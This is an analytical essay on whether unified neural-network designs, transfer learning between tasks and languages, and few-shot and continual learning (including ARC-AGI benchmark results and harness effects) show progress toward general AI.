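Many researchers hope that a method that succeeds at every narrow task will lead to general AI. Fishman and Hancox-Li leave open whether this hope is justified, but they reject a related argument, that neural networks are the right route because they resemble the brain. In 1998 the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly listed six features that a biologically inspired network must have, and artificial networks had two of them. Fishman and Hancox-Li find little improvement since. Backpropagation needs information from across the network, while the brain appears to learn from local signals. Transformers came from work on translation and had no biological inspiration, yet they often outperform convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex.

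This is a good reason to distrust the analogy with the brain, but a weak argument against neural networks as a route to AGI, because a definition of AGI based on capabilities doesn't require the machine to work as people do.

Their argument about path dependence is more damaging. Researchers have spent years building software, skills and intuitions around neural networks, so any other approach starts at a large disadvantage. Every success attracts more investment and adds to that disadvantage, whether or not the method was the best available. Fishman and Hancox-Li give evidence that some apparent victories were partly accidental. When researchers added engineering improvements from transformers to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive on large collections of images. In metric learning, which trains a model to judge how similar two things are, a decade of reported progress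 nearly disappeared after researchers accounted for greater computing power.

Path dependence weakens unification as evidence that AGI is near. A design can spread through habit and shared software as well as merit, so a single design could easily have spread through the field even if AGI were still far away. An official estimating the likelihood that AGI is near should therefore raise her estimate only slightly when another field adopts transformers. She could raise it further if the unified system won a comparison in which developers had put similar effort into the alternatives.

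Fishman and Hancox-Li also doubt that a unified model necessarily has unified mechanisms. At one extreme, it might use the same few procedures for every task. At the other, it might be many separate models "glued" together, in which case success at a hundred tasks would be weak evidence of how it would perform on the next. If training a model on one task improves its performance on another, it probably shares something between them. The joint-training experiments suggest that Gato was somewhere between the two extremes.

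Their last concern is that science would suffer if every laboratory used the same approach. Two unrelated methods that reach the same answer give more confidence than one method alone, and a varied group of models can outperform a group of individually stronger but similar ones. Researchers would lose both advantages, and similar models may also fail in the same way.

The best reply is that transformers overcame path dependence. In 2017, convolutional and recurrent networks had the software, the experts and the published results, but transformers still displaced them. Fishman and Hancox-Li also concede that unification has benefits, since a vision researcher can now borrow techniques from a paper on language. A unified field may therefore explore fewer approaches but improve each one faster.

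The reply holds for network designs but not for learning rules. Transformers could use the same backpropagation software as the networks they replaced, so much of the earlier investment carried over. A method that did not use backpropagation would lack that advantage, so the success of transformers does not indicate how well it would do.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem excludes

The no-free-lunch theorem states that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data. This may seem to rule out a single method for everything.

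Suppose a model has learned the answers to all but three cases in a yes-or-no problem. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of missing answers. If all eight are equally likely, any three guesses will average 1.5 correct, whether they come from a transformer, a simple rule or a coin flip. A method that beats this average on some of the eight sets must fall below it on others.

The theorem does rule out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem. It also rules out learning without assumptions. Every method needs a built-in preference for certain patterns, known as an inductive bias, to generalize from the cases it has seen to new ones.

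The no free lunch theorem allows for one method that works best on all the problems people care about. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most of these have no pattern, but real problems usually do. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and sentences follow grammar. People can't solve problems without patterns either, and the Council's definition of general AI only requires a machine to match people.

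Finding out whether the biases of transformers suit the full range of human tasks therefore requires experiments. Theory offers little help so far. According to Fishman and Hancox-Li, it could not yet describe the biases of even simple neural networks, let alone the large ones developers now use for many kinds of work.

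## Judging transfer learning: how to measure whether knowledge carries over

Training on one task often helps a model with another, and researchers can measure how much by counting the training data it saves. In one experiment, a model trained on ordinary text and then on a little Python code did as well as one trained only on Python, with hundreds of times more of it. Language models can now do everything in the National Science and Technology Council's translation example. But developers achieved this mainly by training them on many languages and kinds of writing at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to transfer.

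### Comparing models with and without the source

In a transfer experiment, the source is the task or data a model trains on first, and the target is the task the researcher wants it to do better. Transfer is positive if training on the source improves performance on the target, and negative if it makes performance worse. Earlier training helped DeepMind's Gato swing up a simulated pole but seemed to hurt its performance at a boxing game.

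Zero-shot performance is a model's score on the target before it has seen any target examples. Few-shot performance is its score after a handful of examples, which the user can often put in the prompt without further training. Neither score measures transfer by itself. A model might get 60% on a zero-shot test because it learned something useful from the source, or because the answers are easy to guess.

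To measure how much knowledge carries over, a researcher trains two models of the same design and size. One trains on the source data and then on the target data, and the other trains only on the same target data. The researcher then scores both on target cases that neither has seen. If each gets 10,000 target examples, and the model trained on the source data scores 70% while the other scores 55%, the source training raised the score by 15 percentage points. The researcher can also keep giving the weaker model more target examples until it reaches 70%. If it needs 50,000 in total, the source training saved 40,000 target examples.

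Examples are usually a better unit than points. Fifteen points may be easy to gain at the bottom of a scale and impossible at the top, whereas people who collect data can estimate roughly what 40,000 examples would cost. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with different amounts of target data, because the same source can help a model with 100 target examples and hinder one with a million.

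### A limit on the error, and when it is useless

It would be convenient to know in advance whether transfer will work. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule learned from the source can do on the target. They considered yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an email is spam. A company might have plenty of labelled emails from its current users (the source) and want a filter for a new user (the target) who has labelled none. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, the result is:

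target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is how often the rule is wrong about the current users' emails. Divergence measures only the differences between the two sets of emails that could matter to the rules under consideration. Any two of these rules may disagree at one rate on the current users' emails and at another on the new user's. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules.

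The researcher can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell which of the two sets each email came from. If the best available classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint rule, the single rule that does best on both sets together. If even that rule does badly, no filter suits both the current users and the new one, and more source data won't help.

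If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 12% and λ is 4%, the new user's error would be at most 21%. Knowing this limit before launching the filter could be useful, but it is often too loose to help.

Suppose two users receive exactly the same kinds of email but give opposite spam labels to 30% of them. The divergence is zero, yet any rule's errors for the two users must add up to at least 30%, so λ is at least 30%. An engineer who looked only at the emails would miss the problem, because measuring λ requires labels from the new user, which the engineer lacks.

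The divergence can also be so large that the limit is uninformative. A classifier can separate English from Chinese by checking the script, so half the divergence is close to its maximum of 100%. The formula then guarantees only an error of no more than about 100%, which is true of any rule. Transfer between the two languages might still work well, because the formula gives only the worst case.

The correction for limited samples causes more trouble. It grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. With a million unlabelled examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the correction adds about 7 percentage points for a VC dimension of 10 and 68 points for a VC dimension of 1,000, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

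Still, the three terms are useful as a checklist even when nobody can calculate them. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that when some target labels exist, the learner can minimise a weighted average of target error and source error. The best weight depends on the divergence and on how much data there is of each kind. In their tests on classifying reviews as positive or negative, intermediate weights beat using only the source, only the target, or counting every example equally.

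### How much Python is English worth?

For large language models, experiments have been more informative than worst-case theory. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some trained only on Python. Others first trained on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without pretraining. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that a simple formula fits it:

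D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constants k, α and β come from the experiments.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T for 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 250 million characters |
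| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 870 million characters |

For text pretraining, multiplying 19,000 by 1,000,000^0.18 (about 12) and 100,000,000^0.38 (about 1,100) gives about 250 million characters. A model with text pretraining and 1 million characters of Python should therefore do about as well as one trained on 251 million characters of Python without pretraining.

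If the developer makes the model ten times larger, D_T rises by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4, to 600 million characters. Using ten times as much Python instead raises D_T by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, to 380 million. Pretraining then contributes 38 characters for each character of Python, down from 250. It therefore helps most when target data is scarce and the model is large.

Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the source is to the target, where a smaller value means they are closer. The exponent β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, so they suspect it depends on the network design and the target, not on the source. They had expected code in other programming languages to help more than it did.

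The formula was fitted to many runs and can be far off for a single one. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a D_T about 475 times the fine-tuning data, but the researchers' plot shows about 1,000 times.

It also works only while target data is scarce. Models with about a million parameters did worse with pretraining than without it once they were trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, and further training on Python did not close the gap. The researchers called this negative transfer "ossification" because the pretrained weights seemed unable to adapt. They did not try very hard to eliminate it through tuning, and they thought large models might behave differently.

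How far pretraining can replace target data probably depends on the pair of tasks. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula with an explicit "transfer gap", G:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. A, α and β are again fitted constants, with new values. As p grows, the pretraining term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, but G stays the same. If the pretraining term is 0.9 and G is 0.1, more pretraining could remove up to 90% of the avoidable loss. If the values are swapped, it could remove at most 10%, and the developer would have to collect more fine-tuning data to reduce the rest.

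G matters for forecasts because, if it is small for most kinds of work, developers could easily extend a general model to jobs with little data, whereas if it is large for many kinds, a lack of data could delay that extension for years. Python is only one target, and a fairly easy one, since code contains English comments and names.

### Translating between languages that were never paired

In the Council's example, a model trained on English–Spanish translation moves on to Chinese–French translation or Russian poetry. The first good test of the translation part came in November 2016, a month after the Council published the example.

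Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one network on several pairs of languages at once. They kept the network's design the same and added a marker for the desired language at the start of each sentence. They then asked for translations between languages that had never been paired in the training examples. One model, for instance, had examples of Portuguese and Spanish each paired with English in both directions, but none of Portuguese paired with Spanish.

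The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. They can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Direction | No direct examples | Translated via English | With direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese to Spanish | 24.75 | 30.91 | 31.50 |
| Spanish to Japanese | 9.14 | 18.00 | – |
| Belarusian to Russian | 56.53 | – | 82.50 |
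| Russian to Belarusian | 58.75 | – | 72.06 |
| Russian to Ukrainian | 21.92 | – | 25.75 |
| Ukrainian to Russian | 16.73 | – | 30.53 |

Zero-shot translation worked, which the researchers had not expected, but it was worse than the alternatives in every comparison. It was much worse for Spanish to Japanese, where translating into English and then into Japanese scored about twice as high.

The result most relevant to the Council's claim comes from a follow-up in which Johnson and colleagues gave the Portuguese–Spanish model about a tenth as many direct examples as they had used to train a separate model for that pair. It scored 31.77, slightly better than the separate model's 31.50. Earlier training on other pairs had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the direct examples, which is close to what the Council meant by learning a new task much more quickly.

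This wasn't quite the Council's test, however, because Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, while Chinese and French are not. The model had also trained on both Portuguese and Spanish beforehand, and the method cannot translate a language missing from the training data. A model trained only on English and Spanish would have had to learn Chinese from scratch.

The researchers looked inside some of the networks for a shared representation of meaning. In a model for English, Japanese and Korean, sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal values in each language. In a Portuguese–Spanish model, the internal values for many of the zero-shot translations formed a separate group, and those translations tended to be worse. This model had apparently learned a common representation for some sentences but not for others.

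### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, made few-shot learning the usual way to think about transfer. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on a large part of the web to predict the next token. A user could describe a task in the prompt, add a few worked examples, and get a usable answer without changing the model's weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher with a few examples than with none.

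Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to suggest why a few examples in a prompt can help so much. For a model of GPT-3's size, text pretraining alone should help as much as training on about 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples should multiply that amount by 2.8. They called the estimate speculative because it applies the formula to a model about a hundred times larger than any they trained and treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data. It still helps explain the size of the improvement, since it suggests that the examples help the model use what it already learned in pretraining.

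In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), a panel of academics listed generalising between tasks as one of three abilities on which progress was making AI more general, but judged that these were only early steps. Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, objected that nobody had made transfer learning work on a very large scale, for many diverse tasks. A single model now produces acceptable documents for dozens of occupations, which weakens the objection as a claim about performance. But this may not show transfer, because the newer models may have trained on similar documents for most of those occupations.

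### Languages that help and hurt each other

The largest public study of transfer between languages is much more recent. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between two languages, they trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mix of source and target. They then counted how many tokens the mixed model needed to reach the same loss:

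transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the mixed model ÷ tokens for the single-language model)

The single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the mixed model needs 84 billion to match it, half of them in the target language, the score is zero, because both models used the same amount of target data and the source language made no difference. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, which means the source language hindered learning.

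English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 target languages shown, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related languages also helped each other, such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. On the scale above, a mixed model would need about 12% and 20% more target-language data, respectively, than a model trained only on the target language. Urdu and Pashto had significantly negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

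Those numbers call for some caution because the researchers trained models to measure fewer than 100 of the 1,444 pairs directly and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The estimates agreed well with the measured pairs, but Urdu and Pashto were not among the ten languages measured directly, so their scores are predictions. Scores also improved as models got larger, which suggests that some of the interference comes from two languages sharing the network's limited capacity.

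Transfer was also often one-sided. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11). A finding that English helps with Swahili would therefore not mean that the reverse is true. Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) provides the scores in a small file, so anyone can look up a particular pair.

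Longpre and colleagues separated the competition for room from the sharing of knowledge by varying the number of languages, K:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^−0.04 / D^b

N is the model's size, D is the amount of data per language, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large both become. Doubling the number of languages raises the model-size term by about 8%, because the languages must share the model's parameters. It lowers the data term by about 3%, because each language benefits a little from the others. So knowledge carries over between languages, but the developer needs a bigger model to benefit from it.

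According to InfoQ (2026), doubling the number of languages a model handles, without making it worse at any of them, requires a model about 1.18 times as large and about 1.66 times as much total data. Each language then needs about 17% less data than before. This saving is modest, and much smaller than the head start that lets a Spanish speaker pick up Italian in a few months.

ATLAS also reports an effect similar to ossification. For building a model for just one language, fine-tuning a multilingual model worked better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers had no clear explanation. Few languages have that much text, so fine-tuning a multilingual model would remain the better choice for most languages.

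### Whether training on mathematics and code improves other abilities

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. If this made a model better at contract law too, developers would not need an automatic checker for every kind of work and could broaden their models much faster. Otherwise, each new field would need its own training.

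The scaling laws don't settle this question, because Hernandez and colleagues studied only next-token prediction and named reinforcement learning as future work, and ATLAS also covers only text prediction. Google's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad isn't evidence of transfer to other subjects either, because both the model's extra training and the contest were in mathematics.

To settle whether training in mathematics carries over to other subjects, a researcher would start with two copies of a single pretrained model, train one on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and leave the other unchanged. The researcher would then test both on contract law and other subjects far from mathematics. Comparing one company's reasoning model with another company's ordinary model would not settle the question, because the two probably also differ in size and training data.

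Training on mathematics may teach a model to write out more reasoning before it answers, which could raise its scores on almost any test and be mistaken for transferred knowledge. Suppose the unchanged copy answers 50% of the legal questions correctly, and the copy trained on mathematics answers 58%. If the unchanged copy reaches 56% when the researcher tells it to reason at the same length, then 6 of the 8 points came from a habit that a prompt could have supplied. Only the other 2 points would be evidence that something deeper carried over. A supporter of transfer could fairly reply that the habit is itself a general skill, and that people are also taught to show their working, but learning it is a small advance if a single instruction can produce the same behavior.

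The researcher should also test for losses. A model might improve at law and physics but get worse at fiction or at recalling facts, and an average score would hide this. Training can also carry unwanted behaviour from one task to another.

### Showing that a task was new

A test of transfer needs a task that the model hasn't trained on. Johnson and colleagues could be sure they had one because they chose every pair of sentences in the training data. A developer who trains a model on much of the web can't be sure what it has seen, since the web contains bilingual sites, subtitles and language lessons. A model that seems to translate between a new pair of languages may have trained on thousands of examples of that pair.

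Contamination is a matter of degree. In the worst case, the test questions themselves have leaked. In a milder case, the questions are new but the model has practised the same task, which is ordinary generalisation. Or the model may have practised only the parts of the task separately, as with the Physical Intelligence robot and the air fryer. People would normally call even this last case transfer, but they may disagree about how much credit to give.

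Hernandez and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, because their text data might have contained some Python. Their larger models did about as well at zero-shot Python as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether Python already in the text explained this result, they added that much more. If it did, they reasoned, doubling the Python should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, so they concluded that most of what they had measured was transfer from text.

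Adding a known amount of Python is a clever check, but the conclusion is less certain than it seems. If the added Python had 3.5 times the original effect, a much smaller amount, under 0.1% of the text, might alone have produced the original effect. This assumes that the benefit is proportional to the amount, which may be wrong. Removing the stray Python and training again would have been a more direct test.

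For the largest models, removal is too expensive to do often, and outsiders can't search training data that the developer keeps private. Even a thorough search can miss a paraphrase or translation of the test. Using questions written after the developer froze the model is a partial safeguard. These questions can't have leaked into the training data, but a new legal question, for example, may closely resemble thousands of old ones.

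A stronger approach is to invent the target task. After the developer has frozen the model, an evaluator could construct a language with its own vocabulary and grammar, write a short textbook and a few thousand translated sentences, and keep them secret until the test. She would then count how many sentences the model needs to reach a set score, and compare this with the number needed by a model without pretraining and by human adults who study the same material. An invented language might still resemble real ones, so several with unusual grammars would be better than one. The result would show how fast the model learns a language it can't have seen in training.

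### Whether the 2016 example has been met

Judged by what they can do, current general-purpose language models meet the Council's wording. They translate Chinese to French and write poems in Russian on request, without a separate system for either task. The Council didn't set a standard for the poetry, so a fluent poem on a chosen subject is enough, though readers will disagree about its quality.

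The Council's claim, however, was about learning, and the evidence for that is less complete. A literal test would train one model on English and Spanish, give it limited material in Chinese, French or Russian, and compare it with a model trained only on that limited material. The experiments on Portuguese and Python closely resemble this test, and in both, the earlier training replaced most of the data that the target language would otherwise have required. They support the claim that knowledge carries over between related languages and from text to code, but they don't show that a model could go from English–Spanish translation to Russian poetry without training on a lot of Russian.

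Developers could put the Russian in the training data, so they never needed to find out whether the skill would carry over. This is the main reason the example turned out to be a weak sign of general AI. In 2016, success seemed to require a system that could apply a skill in a new setting. In practice, developers trained systems on more settings, so far fewer were new. An official who had asked an engineer for the easiest way to pass might have learned of this route in advance and judged a pass fairly likely even if AGI was still far off.

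The researchers who named transfer learning as a challenge were still partly right, because transfer did make it easier to broaden narrow systems. They may not have expected so much of the progress to come from larger models and broader data, without a separate breakthrough in transfer. If that is where the progress came from, transfer should be strongest near the training data and weakest for skills that nobody has written down. An official would then learn more from testing a system on the invented language than from reading another fluent translation.

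## Judging the challenges named after transfer: new tasks and continued learning

The third pathway covers more than transfer learning, and since 2016 researchers have proposed two other obstacles in particular. One is learning an unfamiliar task from little experience. AI improved so quickly at this in 2026 that it no longer looks like a separate barrier, at least in small, self-contained games. The other is continual learning, or acquiring new skills and knowledge after deployment without losing old ones. Current systems can look things up and keep notes, but they don't reliably get better at a job by doing it.

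### Telling an obstacle from a temporary weakness

People can present almost any failure of current models as the remaining obstacle to general AI, so an official needs a way to test that claim.

She can start by checking whether the failure persists as models get larger and newer. If scores rise with every release, ordinary development is already removing the problem. She should also look for the same failure in unrelated tasks. A model that can't solve grid puzzles but quickly learns an unfamiliar accounting system probably has trouble only with grids. Finally, she can see whether a simple workaround removes the failure. If a model succeeds once it can write things in a file, its lack of built-in memory isn't a major obstacle. The workaround has to be general, though, because an engineer who writes a puzzle's strategy into the surrounding software has solved the puzzle for the model.

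A failure that persists, appears everywhere and resists workarounds is probably a real obstacle to current methods, but a change of method may still remove it quickly.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The best-known account of learning from little experience comes from the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and training histories, his formula amounts to:

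intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The full definition expresses these quantities as lengths of computer programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for a real model, so in practice researchers use Chollet's puzzles instead of the formula.

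*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical objection that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure little besides aptitude for that class.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Chollet published his first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, shapes might drop to the bottom edge, as if pulled by gravity. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and people take about 30 seconds on average.

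The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how solvers improved. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further during the test. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, came next. Language models without that step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size and data. So this failure persisted as models grew, and it ended when developers changed how models use computing power during the test.

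ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Some of that skill may have come from extensive training on similar puzzles, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

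Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a much smaller model, with 75 million parameters and trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip, solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. This is the company's own result, but it also suggests that a narrow system can get a score that once looked like a sign of general reasoning, much as Deep Blue did at chess. *PotARCin* (2026) further questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

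### ARC-AGI-3 and the scores to late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to try the controls, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation made 135 games and kept 110 private.

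The score depends on how many moves the player needs on first meeting the game:

level score = (moves by the human baseline ÷ moves by the model)²

The baseline comes from members of the public who completed the level, and a cap limits how much credit a model can get for beating the baseline. A model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

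The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept only those that at least two of each game's ten testers solved completely. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate shows why a model that scores 50% isn't necessarily half as good as an ordinary person.

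These are the scores on ARC Prize's standard setup. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the three between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The March 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* interpreted poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". This interpretation was reasonable given the evidence then available, but it held up for only about six months.

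### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game. The two harnesses ran the same games but differ in what the model keeps between moves.

A reasoning model generates a lot of private reasoning before each move. With the Standard harness, the model loses that reasoning after the move and keeps only the visible notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

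| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous numbers also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the comparison hardly changes. Oddly, Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps, with no private reasoning, Astra put more of its working into the notes that were kept.

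The Standard figure measures how well a model learns a new game when it has to decide what to write down, and it allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well the model learns with the memory features its developer built, which is closer to how customers use the model.

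TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. That criticism is right, but the headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already tried retained reasoning and compaction on Sol, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra got 99.9% on harder games with similar help, so the model must account for a large part of the improvement.

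### Whether learning new tasks is still an obstacle

With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It often wrote a game's rules in its own compact notation and used that to plan. The low move counts are strong evidence by Chollet's standard, because moves are the experience a player gets in the new game.

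Counting moves omits the rest of his formula, including what a model learned in training. The Decoder notes that developers of later models could study the format once it was public. The best available check is Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. An official should want the same comparison for Astra before treating its score as evidence of general ability.

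Cost also qualifies the 99.9% score. The Astra run that achieved it cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another, so it had mostly solved particular games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, gave Opus 5 simpler help, with only files, search and the ability to run code, and its developers report that the model solved every level. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction are general in this sense.

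Learning a small new game therefore fails two of the three checks for an obstacle, since scores rose within months and a general workaround removed most of the remaining difficulty. It is less clear whether the same holds for unrelated tasks. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

### Why networks forget

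Astra's two scores concern memory within a single game, whereas continual learning concerns what a system retains after hundreds of different tasks. The oldest difficulty in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines this as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks when a model trains on new data, and traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen (1989).

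A model with two weights can show how learning a new task erases an old one. The model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Task A has inputs 1 and 1 and the correct answer 2. Training on A with both weights starting at zero sets each to 1. Task B has inputs 1 and 0 and the correct answer 3. Training on B changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and stops when w₁ reaches 3. The model is now correct on B but outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on A. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on B leaves w₂ at 1.

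*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) lists the usual remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which would lead the model to weights of 3 and −1. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights, so it would keep w₁ closer to 1, which preserves performance on A but reduces it on B. A third approach penalises the model when its answers drift from those of an earlier version.

Developers can also reduce forgetting by choosing different training examples. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares training a model on its own attempts at programming problems with training it to copy answers from a "teacher" version of itself. The model trained to copy learned less and forgot more of its other abilities. Developers can therefore already limit forgetting during a planned round of training, but doing so safely after every working day, with no engineer checking the result,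 would be much harder.

### Changing the weights or keeping notes

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights unchanged. The system can instead write notes, search a database or keep a long record of past work in its context. Notes are exact, and people can read, correct or delete them. But the system has to find the right note at the right moment, and a description of a skill, such as a page of advice on riding a bicycle, may not be enough to produce the skill.

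Changing a model's weights lets it use new knowledge without a search, but may make it worse at other things. The Russian business site Инк describes a Georgia Tech experiment that shows both effects. Researchers invented elections, disasters and sports results for 2030 to 2035, so no model could have seen the facts before. Their method, Synapse, trains a model on artificial news stories and questions about these events. Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% using one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was especially clear when a question linked several events. But the updated models sometimes did worse on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which an ordinary database search remained better.

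Neither approach has yet produced an agent that dependably learns on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting the spread of disease, and measured the gain from experience separately from what a model could already do. Agents often inferred too much from the latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Special memory systems didn't fix these problems, and they did worse than simply leaving past work in the context.

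*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) covers several other new tests and adds its own, in which an agent works through a series of machine-learning research projects. The test measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it finishes.

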